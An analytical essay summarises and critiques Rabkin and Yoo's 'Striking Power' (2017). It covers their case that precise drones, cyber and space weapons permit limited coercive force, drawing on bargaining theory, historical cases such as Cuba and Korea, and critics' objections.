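# The central argument of "Striking Power" (2017) by Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo

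## What does "Striking Power" argue?

In *Striking Power: How Cyber, Robots, and Space Weapons Change the Rules for War* (2017), the American law professors Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo argue that precise weapons let states put pressure on one another with small attacks, so that fewer disputes end in large wars. They want governments to read the legal limits on force more loosely, and they expect states to use force more often as a result, but in smaller amounts.

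Encounter Books, a nonprofit in New York, published Rabkin and Yoo's book in September 2017. Rabkin teaches at George Mason University and spent more than two decades in the government department at Cornell. Yoo teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. He served in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush, where he wrote the memos that, according to KQED's *UC Law Professor John Yoo on Changing the Rules of War* (2017), argued that waterboarding might be legal.

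Also in 2017, Yoo published "Embracing the Machines: Rationalist War and New Weapons Technologies" in the *California Law Review* (listed in Bookforum's *War and new weapons technologies*). The article and the book probably grew out of one project, since the ECU Libraries catalogue (2017) lists the online version of the book as *Embracing the Machines*. "Rationalist war" refers to the view that war happens when rational states fail to reach a deal both would prefer to fighting, which Rabkin and Yoo draw on in chapter 2 of the book.

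In the preface, Rabkin and Yoo divide the seven chapters into three parts. Chapters 1 and 2, "We Must Think Anew" and "Returning to Coercion", make the strategic case by explaining how technology has changed war, which threats remain, and why smaller uses of force might meet them. Chapters 3 and 4 cover legal history. Chapter 3 runs from ancient Greece to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War to show that British and American governments long accepted attacks on civilian property, though not the deliberate massacre of civilians. In chapter 4, "How the Law of War Was Hijacked", Rabkin and Yoo blame the stricter modern rules on the politics of a diplomatic conference in the 1970s. Chapters 5 to 7 apply the strategic and legal arguments to robots, cyber weapons and space. A reader may accept only one of these arguments, either thinking small, precise attacks useful but wanting to keep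 the present limits, or accepting the legal history but doubting that the attacks will work.

### Coercion and the law

Coercion means using or threatening harm to change an opponent's decision rather than to destroy its ability to fight. One of Rabkin and Yoo's examples is the American bombing of Tripoli in 1986, after the United States had accused Libya of involvement in an attack on American soldiers in a Berlin nightclub. They concede in chapter 1 that the bombing did not make it much harder for Libya to organise further attacks. It was meant to make Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan ruler, expect punishment for them. The raid was also an example of limited force, meaning an attack that a state deliberately keeps small to put pressure on an opponent without starting a full war.

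Rabkin and Yoo consider the raid a success and write in chapter 2 that it forced Tripoli to reduce its support for terrorism. That assessment is too favorable. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people, and a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the murders.

Two sets of rules apply to a raid like this. The first governs when a state may use force at all. On the usual reading of the United Nations Charter, a state may do so only in defense against an armed attack or with permission from the Security Council. The second, the law of war, governs how states may use force once fighting has begun. Its most comprehensive modern text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, the treaty allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilians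 or civilian objects. Military objectives are, roughly, things that contribute to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

The United States never ratified the Protocol. President Ronald Reagan declined to submit it to the Senate and called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", mainly because it gave combatant status to irregular fighters who do not distinguish themselves from civilians. Many lawyers nonetheless treat its provisions as evidence of customary law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed. If the Protocol's rules are old custom, the American refusal to ratify changes little. Rabkin and Yoo therefore need to show that the rules are a recent invention, which is why the book includes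 two chapters of history.

Rabkin and Yoo object that these rules assume a contest between armies. The rules fit the Tripoli raid badly, because if a strike is not meant to weaken the enemy's forces, it is hard to name the military advantage that would justify the deaths of Gaddafi's relatives. They blame the law for this poor fit, though one could as easily conclude that the raid was wrong.

### The chain of argument

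Rabkin and Yoo do not number the steps of their case, but it comes to this:

1. The main threats to peace now come from weapons proliferation, terrorism, civil wars and regional aggression, more than from war between great powers. (Claim of fact.)
2. States use too little force against these threats, because peace is a public good and war is costly. (Claim of fact, resting largely on economic theory.)
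3. Economic sanctions, the usual substitute for force, hurt whole populations. (Claim of fact.)
4. New weapons make force cheaper and more precise. (Fact for some weapons in use by 2017, forecast for the rest.)
5. States therefore gain options between words and war, and will settle more disputes without a large war. (Forecast.)
6. The law should let states use these options. (Recommendation.)

*Striking Power* supports its account of current threats mostly by counting wars and deaths. Chapter 2 cites estimates that civil wars account for about 80 percent of deaths from armed conflict since 1945, and that they last six years on average, against three months for wars between states. The book also points to the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda and ISIS, and pressure by large states on their neighbours, such as Russia's disguised seizure of Crimea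 in 2014 and China's building of bases on reefs in the South China Sea. Rabkin and Yoo argue that Russia and China take care to stay below the level that would provoke a serious military response. This description holds up for the decades before 2017. Rabkin and Yoo also used it to suggest that the war to reverse Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait might be the last of its kind for some time, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than five years after the book came out.

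The claim that states use too little force is the least familiar part of the argument, but an important one. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay. Suppose that ten states would each gain 10 from the end of a regional war, and that ending it costs 30. Together they would gain 100, but no state would recover its costs by acting alone, so the war goes on. If new weapons cut the cost to 8, any one of the ten would have reason to act by itself. This is why the cost of force matters so much to Rabkin and Yoo. Their own examples of free-riding are the European members of NATO that underfund their armed forces and the nineteenth-century United States, which traded across seas that the British navy kept open. They conclude that nations today "will use force too little, not too much".

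*Striking Power* treats potential casualties as a greater obstacle to intervention than financial cost. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, outside governments withdrew their peacekeepers for fear of being drawn into the conflict. Five years later, NATO did intervene over Kosovo, but its aircraft bombed Serbia for ten weeks from above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences, and the alliance took no casualties. Rabkin and Yoo see Kosovo as the limit of what Western publics will risk for other people's safety, whereas drones and cyberattacks put no pilots at risk.

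This reasoning has a gap. In the example above, the outlay of 30 ends the war, but real interventions are less reliable. Rabkin and Yoo admit in chapter 1 that most of the recent ones "did not produce permanent peace". Force can also harm outsiders. They blame the late and ineffective Western campaign in Libya in 2011 for the stream of refugees that followed. A state that ignores the harm it does to third parties will use too much force, just as one that ignores the benefits to them will use too little. Economic theory does not settle which error is larger. That depends on what interventions have achieved, and the book's evidence on this is mixed.

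Governments that will not fight have usually turned to sanctions, and Rabkin and Yoo make a strong point that the law permits sanctions while forbidding attacks that would do civilians less harm. The sanctions of the 1990s on Haiti, Serbia and Iraq covered civilian goods and services such as oil and banking. In Serbia, by the figures in chapter 1, average income fell by half, and unemployment and extreme poverty affected half the population, though war and the government's money-printing did part of that damage. The UN Charter expressly lets the Security Council order such measures, including the complete interruption of trade, post and radio. Yet Additional Protocol I forbids an attack on a civilian power station even if it would only turn the lights off for a day, which is far less harm than years of sanctions can do. Rabkin and Yoo expect drones and cyber attacks to put pressure on an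 economy more precisely and quickly than sanctions do, leaving the target less time to adapt.

Still, Rabkin and Yoo compare the least targeted sanctions with best-case cyber attacks. Cutting off a capital's electricity also affects the whole city, including its hospitals, and nobody in 2017 had much experience of how well such an attack could be contained. Sanctions also sometimes work, and in chapter 2 Rabkin and Yoo credit them with bringing Iran to the negotiating table over its nuclear programme.

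Rabkin and Yoo use troop numbers to support their claim that using force now takes fewer resources. The United States and its allies mobilised 600,000 troops to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. The coalition that overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003 used a little over a third as many, and the Western powers that helped Libyan rebels topple Gaddafi sent no ground troops. These numbers show that a government can be brought down with fewer soldiers than before, but not that the result will last, and in Iraq and Libya it did not.

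Stuxnet suits the thesis better. This computer virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Rabkin and Yoo say that it may have set the programme back a few years without directly injuring anyone, and that uncertainty about its origin made it easier for both sides to avoid escalation. Much of the other technology they describe, including armed robot sentries and orbital defences against nuclear missiles, was still a prospect when they wrote.

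*Striking Power* argues that states would gain a way to respond when an invasion would be excessive and a protest useless. Its recurring example is Syria. In 2013 President Barack Obama threatened air strikes over the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, then accepted a deal to remove the stockpile, but Bashar al-Assad's government later used such weapons again. In April 2017 President Donald Trump responded to another chemical attack by firing 59 Tomahawk cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. This was the kind of limited force the book recommends, but Tomahawks had been used in combat since 1991, so Obama had the same option in 2013. He lacked the will to use it, or confidence that it would work, and better technology would not directly have given him either.

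Chapter 2 contains two arguments about such options. The first is that strong states would police weak or reckless ones by striking earlier and more often, before a weapons programme or a terrorist plot matures. The second is that great powers would use small attacks to show one another how strong and determined they are, and so reach a settlement before a crisis turns into war. The public-goods argument supports only the policing. The hope of fewer large wars depends on the bargaining theory of war, which Rabkin and Yoo present only as "a possible theory that supports our intuition".

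Rabkin and Yoo would let states act before an attack is imminent when the potential harm is great enough, and strike some civilian property so long as the means are not lethal. They want governments to read the UN Charter more permissively and to let rules for new weapons grow out of practice, as the older customs of war did, rather than from a new treaty. Reviewing the book for the national-security site Lawfare in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, Vitkowsky (2017) predicted that it was "likely to irritate, if not infuriate" specialists in the field. One difficulty is that a looser rule would also give Russia and China the freedom that Rabkin and Yoo discuss mainly for the United States and its allies.

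### Limits the authors accept

Rabkin and Yoo hedge their argument more than the title suggests. In chapter 1 they write that technology "does not make statecraft obsolete", and they say they do not believe in magic bullets that would make an opponent give in after one volley. They note that command of the air did not win Algeria for France in the 1950s or Afghanistan for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and that air attacks "cannot control territory". They also acknowledge that the side with the better weapons may care less about the outcome and give up first, that new weapons may breed complacency about striking first, and that killings that an intervention stops may resume once it ends.

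These admissions narrow the thesis. Making strikes easier and less risky helps where difficulty or risk was what held a government back, as it may have been with Iran's centrifuges. It helps much less where the hard part is holding ground or building a lasting government afterwards, because drones do little to make that work easier.

Rabkin and Yoo insist that they are "not arguing for a world without law". They would keep the old ban on deliberately killing unarmed civilians or disarmed soldiers, but relax the protection for civilian property and infrastructure.

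## Why would more ways to use force mean less war?

Rabkin and Yoo hope that more frequent small attacks will lead to fewer large wars. They base this hope on the bargaining theory of war, which they set out in chapter 2 under the heading "Using Force to Commit to Peace". They write that their account does not depend on this theory alone, but they give no other worked-out reason to expect great powers to fight one another less.

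The theory has two main sources. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because even enemies share an interest in avoiding damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon turned this into a puzzle. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. He pointed out that the lack of a world government to prevent war, or the expectation of gaining from one, might explain why a state wants to fight, but not why it cannot find a deal it would like better. Rabkin and Yoo compare war to a lawsuit. If both parties knew the verdict in advance, they would settle and save the legal fees.

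### The arithmetic of a deal

In chapter 2, the value of a war to a state is its chance of winning times the value of what it would win, minus the cost of fighting. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each, that they can divide it, and that war would cost each of them 15. Both put A's chance of winning at 60%. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 45, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 25, so A must get less than 75. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 45 and 75 than with war. This is the bargaining range, and its width of 30 is the sum of the two sides' war costs.

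The two sides may instead disagree about A's chance of winning. If A believes it has an 80% chance, it will want at least 65. If B believes A has only a 40% chance, it will concede at most 55. No deal then satisfies both, although each would still like to avoid the cost of a war.

Suppose A then carries out a small strike on one of B's radar stations. The strike succeeds, and B raises its estimate of A's chances to 50%. B's defences also do better than A expected, so A lowers its own estimate to 70%. A now wants at least 55 and B will concede up to 65, so any deal between those figures is possible. A deal exists when the gap between the two estimates, in points, is smaller than the combined cost of war. The strike cut the gap from 40 to 20, which is below the combined cost of 30.

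A strike could also widen the gap between the two sides' estimates. If B had shot down A's missiles, B might have cut its estimate of A's chances to 30%, while A blamed bad luck and kept its own estimate at 80%.

Rabkin and Yoo depart from the theory in one place, where they suggest that if Beijing values Taiwan far more than Washington does, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Unequal values alone do not have this effect. If the island is worth 200 to Beijing and 50 to Washington, war costs each 15, and Beijing has a 60% chance of winning, then Beijing would accept anything above 52.5% of what is in dispute, and Washington anything that left it more than 10%. Any split that gave Beijing between 52.5% and 90% would therefore satisfy both. Such a split is hard to arrange because nobody knows how to hand over, for example, 70% of an island's sovereignty. Fearon thinks that states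 can usually get around this problem with payments or concessions on other issues, though he grants that domestic politics often rules such trades out.

### Why rivals cannot just tell each other

If two governments pooled what they knew about their forces, they should arrive at roughly the same estimate. Their estimates differ because each has private information (knowledge of its own strength and resolve that its rival lacks) and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may bluff to get a better deal, while a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise.

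Fearon illustrates the second problem with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence than Russia and knew how much its own army had improved, but it had no useful way to tell the Russians, because they would not have believed a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. In July 1914, Russia's warnings that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia were true, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg.

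The theory's remedy is a costly signal, an act that a rival believes because a bluffer would not accept the sacrifice it requires. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart gives the Cold War example of the thousands of American troops in Germany who "were deployed to die". They could not have won a ground war against the Soviet Union, but their deaths would have drawn the United States into one, which made the American promise to defend Europe easier to believe.

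Rabkin and Yoo first argue that limited attacks can serve as costly signals. A government with drones and cyber weapons can take a series of small steps, each of which uses up resources, reveals some capability and brings war a little closer. The more steps there are before war, they write, "the more opportunity nations have to jump off".

This is plausible, but the theory is less encouraging than they suggest. Fearon includes limited military engagements among the ways to make a threat believable, but warns that costly signals do not remove the risk of war and may even increase it. The acts that best separate the determined from the bluffers often carry a real danger of war, since bluffers fear that danger most. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling similarly described nuclear crises as competitions in taking risks, in which limited fighting puts pressure on both sides partly because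 it might get out of hand. A strike that everyone knows will stay small therefore applies much less pressure.

Cyber weapons have the same problem that Japan faced in 1904. If A's attack reveals how A can get into B's networks, B learns what to repair, and A may no longer have the capability it proved.

### Can small punishments make promises hold?

Rabkin and Yoo's second mechanism addresses the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. This problem can cause war even between states that agree about everything else. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% today but will be 90% in a few years. War will then be worth less than nothing to B, so A will be able to demand the whole territory without a fight. A would gladly promise now to demand less, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. War today is worth 25 to B,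 so B does better to attack now unless A can give it enough in the meantime to make up for the later loss.

Rabkin and Yoo argue that precise weapons would give states "more measured ways" to punish a violation without abandoning the whole agreement. That could help with small violations. If cheating on an arms inspection is worth 3 to A, and B can reliably answer with a cyber attack that does 5 in damage, A has reason not to cheat. But a punishment of 5 will not stop a much stronger A from taking another 30. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause the commitment problems that lead to war, and small punishments are least effective in those cases.

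New weapons could create commitment problems. Suppose A's chance of winning is 80% if A attacks first and 40% if B does, perhaps because the first cyber attack blinds the other side's air defences. Both states know these figures. A needs at least 65 to be better off waiting, while B will hold back only if A gets less than 55, so under any deal at least one state would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals that both states would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle. Rabkin and Yoo worry about weapons that a state must use early or lose. They blame this danger on legal limits on targets, but a cyber weapon that a software update can disable creates the same pressure to strike early, whatever the law permits.

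### Cuba and Korea

Rabkin and Yoo's main historical cases are the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Korean War. Neither involved the new weapons, so at most they can show that limited force helps rivals reach a deal.

The Cuban missile crisis is the better case. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had the navy blockade the island and put American nuclear forces on high alert. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Rabkin and Yoo read the blockade as a signal that Kennedy was willing to use force. The blockade also supports their argument well because it gave both governments several days to negotiate, which an immediate air strike would not have done.

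But the blockade worked very differently from a drone strike or a computer virus. It was public, everyone knew who had ordered it, and it put American sailors in the path of Soviet ships and submarines. During the crisis a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and the captain of a Soviet submarine near the blockade reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The danger probably helped make Kennedy's threat believable, and a weapon that removed it might have weakened the threat. Kennedy also used ordinary warships for his middle option, so the case gives little reason to think that leaders need new weapons to have one.

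In Korea, the United States and China fought for more than two years without extending the ground war beyond the peninsula or using nuclear weapons. Rabkin and Yoo follow Schelling in treating these limits as a form of bargaining. They argue that by enduring heavy casualties, each side showed that it would not accept a border far from the old one at the 38th parallel. In their view, this also made the 1953 armistice credible, because breaking it would mean more heavy casualties for little gain.

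That may explain how the war ended, but some two to three million people had died by then, most of them civilians. If this was a signal, it was about as destructive as the wars that signals should prevent. Fearon lists Korea among the wars commonly blamed on misjudged resolve. In this view, North Korea did not expect the United States to defend the South, and the United States did not expect China to defend the North.

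The Korean War in late 1950 is an especially awkward case for the book, because it shows that states can use small attacks to hide their strength as well as to reveal it. China had warned through India's ambassador that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but Washington discounted the warning. Chinese troops attacked in late October, beat American and South Korean units, and withdrew after less than two weeks. The withdrawal was probably meant to lure the Americans forward rather than to send a message. Either way, the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, had seen Chinese forces in action, and he still underestimated them and resumed his advance. A much larger Chinese offensive then drove his army out of North Korea.

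### What happens when war gets cheaper

Rabkin and Yoo mention critics who fear that cheaper weapons will make war more common, and reply that "this view is mistaken". But the theory they rely on partly supports the critics. After the strike on the radar station, A's estimate was 70% and B's was 50%. If war costs each side only 5 instead of 15, A wants at least 65 and B will concede at most 55. The lower cost of war has eliminated every deal both sides would accept, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

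Lowering the cost of war can also tempt a state to demand more. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 60%, but A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 30, with every value equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. In Fearon's model, if war costs A 15, A does best to demand 67.5, and there is a 25% chance that B will fight. If war costs A only 5, A does best to demand 72.5, and the chance of war rises to about 42%. Fearon proves that some risk of war always remains in such a game once the cost to the side making the demand is low enough. If both sides' costs fall in the same proportion, though, the risk in this example stays at 25%, so the danger here comes from a weapon that lowers the cost of war mainly for the state making demands.

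Rabkin and Yoo could reasonably reply that drones and cyber weapons let a country make small attacks with few losses, but a war between the United States and China would still be ruinous, so both countries would still prefer many possible deals to fighting. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (2019), Sterbenz and Trager support this distinction between small attacks and major war. They examine drones together with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and argue that these weapons reduce the losses from sending force abroad but not the losses from war against an enemy that can hit back hard.

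The same fact weakens the signal, because a state has to show that it would bear losses close to those of the war it threatens. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that sending cheap machines against a nuclear power would be "vastly insufficient" to show this, and that states would still have to put lives at risk.

Signals that require little sacrifice work better against weak opponents, because the threatened war would require little sacrifice too. But Sterbenz and Trager expect more conflict with these opponents. Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning something worth 20. War is worth fighting if its losses from fighting would be 5, but not if they would be 20. The strong state may also depend more on its reputation, since it risks too little in private talks to make its threats convincing. Both sides may then fight over small matters to avoid looking weak. So small strikes look most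 persuasive against weak states and least persuasive between great powers, whose wars Rabkin and Yoo most hope to prevent.

### Can a cheap threat be convincing?

Rabkin and Yoo write that costlier signals are more credible, but they also recommend the new weapons because these are cheap. Zegart offers a way to reconcile these claims by arguing that a costly signal, such as sending ground troops, shows that a government is willing to start a fight but not that it will keep fighting. Drones put no pilots at risk, and the Reaper, a standard American model, cost about $12 million in 2014, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter. A threat to keep sending drones is believable because the government could easily carry it out.

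Zegart developed the argument in "Cheap Fights, Credible Threats" (2018), which considers future drones that are faster and stealthier and could survive in defended airspace. She argues that drones also make punishment more certain, and compares this with research on crime. Studies of traffic cameras found that small, near-certain fines reduced red-light violations more than extra patrols and larger fines did.

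Her evidence includes a survey of 259 experienced foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, they took it while attending classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. Their answers led her to conclude that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones can show resolve in new ways.

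The survey is useful because its respondents were military officers, while most research on threats relies on students or the general public. But the threats were hypothetical, and Zegart accepts that no survey can reproduce the stakes of a real crisis. Foreign officers at American military colleges also come mostly from friendly countries, so they may judge American threats differently from officers in Iran or North Korea.

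Zegart limits her main claim to states with armed drones that confront states without them. In her survey, 80% of the officers expected no more than 50 countries to have such drones within a decade, which would leave many such pairs. Russia and China have armed drones, so her argument supports Rabkin and Yoo on policing more than on preventing great-power war. A believable threat of more drone strikes is also weak evidence that a government would fight a larger war, so a target that can tolerate the strikes has no reason to give in.

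Other researchers are less hopeful, even when the opponent is weak. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto studied drones in counterterrorism, and the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises their findings. They agree that drones do heavy damage to terrorist groups, but find them poorly suited to coercion. Constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to communicate a clear threat, and harder still to assure people that the strikes will stop if they comply.

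### Signals without a sender

Cyber attacks can also fail to show resolve because their source may be unclear. Rabkin and Yoo count the doubt about Stuxnet's origin as an advantage, but B learns nothing about A's resolve if it blames C for the attack or takes a breakdown for an accident. B also cannot meet A's demand if A has not made one.

A government can still send a message with a secret attack if the victim's government works out who was responsible or the attacker tells it privately. Because the public need not know, the victim can back down without humiliation. But the attacker has also avoided the political risk of making a public threat, so the victim has one less reason to believe that more attacks will follow.

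Borghard and Lonergan applied the theory of coercion to cyber operations in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). In *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (2023), they argue that states can deter cyber attacks through denial, which means persuading an attacker that it will not achieve its aim. Denial depends more on strong defences than on the ability to hurt. Rabkin and Yoo instead emphasise threats of punishment, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy that Borghard and Lonergan argue fits cyberspace badly.

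Some cyber capabilities might still serve as costly signals. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security site, considers threats based on zero-day exploits, which use software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Good ones are expensive to find and lose much of their value once the victim can fix the flaw. A state that deliberately gives one up therefore makes a sacrifice that a bluffer might refuse to make, but it has to identify itself to get the benefit.

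Rivals might also learn the limits from frequent small attacks. Borghard, writing as Erica Lonergan (2022), describes the strategist Michael Fischerkeller's view that states in constant contact in cyberspace will gradually develop a shared understanding of acceptable behaviour. Rabkin and Yoo hope for something similar, but the understanding Fischerkeller describes concerns how states treat one another's networks. Two states could respect it fully and still go to war over Taiwan.

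## What would the weapons do, and what would the law have to allow?

A strategy of small strikes needs weapons that can hit one target and spare what is around it. In chapters 5 to 7, Rabkin and Yoo consider robots, cyber weapons and weapons in orbit for this purpose. They conclude that each would be most useful against targets that the law now protects.

### Robots

The evidence on robots comes mainly from drones. In chapter 5, Rabkin and Yoo cite estimates that the United States carried out 389 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. For 2006 to 2015, they put the dead at 2,789 militants and 158 civilians, which means about one in nineteen of the dead was a civilian.

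Later in the same chapter, Rabkin and Yoo mention much less favourable outside estimates of more than 3,000 suspected militants and more than a thousand civilians killed across the Middle East and East Africa, which would make the civilian share about a quarter. For Pakistan alone, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated about 420 to 970 civilian deaths. In 2016 the American government reported a far lower range of 64 to 116 civilian deaths from 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015, in all the countries it struck outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

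The counts differ mainly because it was hard to establish who the dead were. Most strikes in Pakistan hit remote areas that reporters could rarely reach, and officials and villagers often disagreed about whether a dead man had been a fighter. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later showed otherwise. The figure of 158 is therefore probably too low.

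Rabkin and Yoo compare drones with an easy standard, the bombing of the Second World War and Vietnam, when air forces would have dropped thousands of bombs to get the same result. The gain over modern piloted aircraft is smaller, and they accept that drones fire the same missiles with about the same accuracy. But drones give their crews more time, so a crew can watch a man for weeks and wait until he is alone. Commanders can also send a drone low enough to check a target, since they would lose only a machine. Over Kosovo, NATO kept its pilots too high to do this.

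These advantages reduce the deaths from each strike, but not necessarily the total. By the book's figures, the United States carried out 11 strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007 and 117 in 2010 alone. If many of those strikes would not have happened without drones, the technology led to additional civilian deaths.

Rabkin and Yoo extend the argument to autonomous weapons. Some already exist for defence, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which fires on incoming missiles under computer control. In *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives* (2017), an essay adapted from chapter 5, they write that machines that take humans out of the decision to fire "could elevate the humanity of combat". A robot does not panic, tire or fear for its life, so it might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. They argue that armies should use robots if they do make fewer mistakes.

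In 2017 there was little evidence that this condition could be met outside narrow tasks such as missile defence. Rabkin and Yoo quote critics, including Human Rights Watch, who doubt that software can reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and who ask who would answer for a machine's war crime. Rabkin and Yoo reply that commanders, and perhaps designers, could answer for "the foreseeable decisions of their robots". That does not resolve the hard cases, which are the decisions that nobody foresaw. They also point out that land mines already kill without a human decision, but mines are an awkward precedent because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

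Stuart Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher at Berkeley, worries more about the number of autonomous weapons than about their accuracy. A remotely piloted drone needs a crew, so the number of crews limits how many drones an attacker can use. Autonomy removes that limit. In an email in East Bay Express' *UC Berkeley Professor Calls for Speeding Up the Drone Arms Race*, Russell argues that a handful of people could launch tens of millions of weapons and wipe out a nation or an ethnic group. He calls autonomous weapons "a new and easily proliferated form of WMD". Since Rabkin and Yoo count the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the main threats to peace, he finds their support for an arms race in autonomous weapons "self-contradictory at best".

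Rabkin and Yoo would probably answer with the book's conclusion, which calls the new technologies "weapons of less destruction" because they can pick out their targets. But a machine that can recognise people can pick out victims for a massacre as well as spare bystanders. Russell's numbers also look less fanciful now that the war in Ukraine has made it routine to build drones by the million. A government can consistently want a weapon and try to keep it from others, as the nuclear powers do, but Rabkin and Yoo offer no way to do this with robots, and they think limits on robots would be almost impossible to verify.

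### Cyber weapons

Cyber weapons can disrupt a country without physically destroying anything. Rabkin and Yoo think warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" are overblown, and write in chapter 6 that nobody had yet died from a cyber attack. Most hackers only copy information. Others shut down networks, as they did to Estonian government websites in 2007 during a dispute with Russia, or wipe computers, as they did at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Breaking machinery, as Stuxnet did, can take years of spying on a single target.

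Cyber attacks are attractive for coercion because the attacker can choose one network, set an end date and let the victim recover. Rabkin and Yoo suggest cutting a hostile state's electricity or mobile phones for a few days after it has sponsored a terrorist attack. The short duration is also a weakness. Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences in 2007 before bombing a nuclear site there, but it needed them disabled for only one raid. In a longer war, the Syrians would have had time to find and repair the fault.

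Rabkin and Yoo also argue that civilian networks may be safer targets than military ones. A government that finds intruders in its military command system may think an invasion is coming and strike first, whereas a power cut leaves its forces able to defend it. This is a serious point about nuclear powers, for whom such a mistake would be most dangerous. But an invader might also begin by cutting the power, so a blackout could cause the same alarm.

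Some cyber attacks are also hard to contain. Rabkin and Yoo argue that a virus written for one system will rarely do much harm to others, because computer systems differ from one another more than human bodies do. In a second review of the book, the Federalist Society's *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, Vitkowsky replies that viruses often spread beyond their targets, citing NotPetya as one example. The program, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, entered Ukrainian companies through accounting software in June 2017. It soon crippled firms elsewhere, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, and American officials later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

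In chapter 6, Rabkin and Yoo's legal argument is mostly against the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations. Legal experts wrote it under the auspices of a NATO-linked centre in Estonia, and the second edition, from 2017, contains 154 rules. The experts apply the rules of Additional Protocol I to cyber operations in armed conflict, and Rabkin and Yoo object that customary law comes from what states do. No state had openly fought a cyber war, so they think the experts were guessing. They add that war at sea has long had its own rules, which let navies seize merchant ships with purely civilian cargoes, and that cyberspace may need its own rules too.

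Their best example is retaliation against a hostile state whose hackers attack American banks. If the Protocol's rules apply to the response, the United States may attack only military objectives. Destroying the hackers' computers would bring hardly any military advantage, because the hackers can move to other machines. Shutting down the hostile state's banks might deter it, but the rules would forbid this because the banks are civilian.

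But Rabkin and Yoo make the manual sound stricter than it is. It defines a cyber attack as an operation that could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of its experts did not think an interruption met this test if the victim could restore the system without replacing parts. Much of the temporary disruption that Rabkin and Yoo favour may therefore not count as an attack, in which case the ban on attacking civilian objects would not cover it. A blackout likely to kill hospital patients would still count as an attack.

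Governments have since accepted part of what the experts assumed. In 2021 a UN group from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that the law of war applies to cyber operations during armed conflict. The group did not settle how and when principles such as distinction apply.

### Space

Rabkin and Yoo expect the least bloodshed from attacks in space. Satellites have no crews, so if attackers spare the International Space Station and the few other craft with people aboard, "the likelihood of the collateral death of civilians is virtually zero". Disabling a few satellites could also weaken an enemy's forces or, like a naval blockade, hurt its economy. According to chapter 7, commercial satellites carried about 25 percent of American military communications in the 1991 Gulf War and 85 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rabkin and Yoo would allow attacks even on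 purely civilian satellites if other ways of applying pressure would do more harm.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does little to prevent this. It forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or claiming sovereignty over any part of space. On the moon and other celestial bodies, it also forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. Rabkin and Yoo point out that the treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space, or weapons fired at satellites from the ground. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, by contrast, prohibits all military measures on that continent, so governments knew how to write a complete ban when they wanted one.

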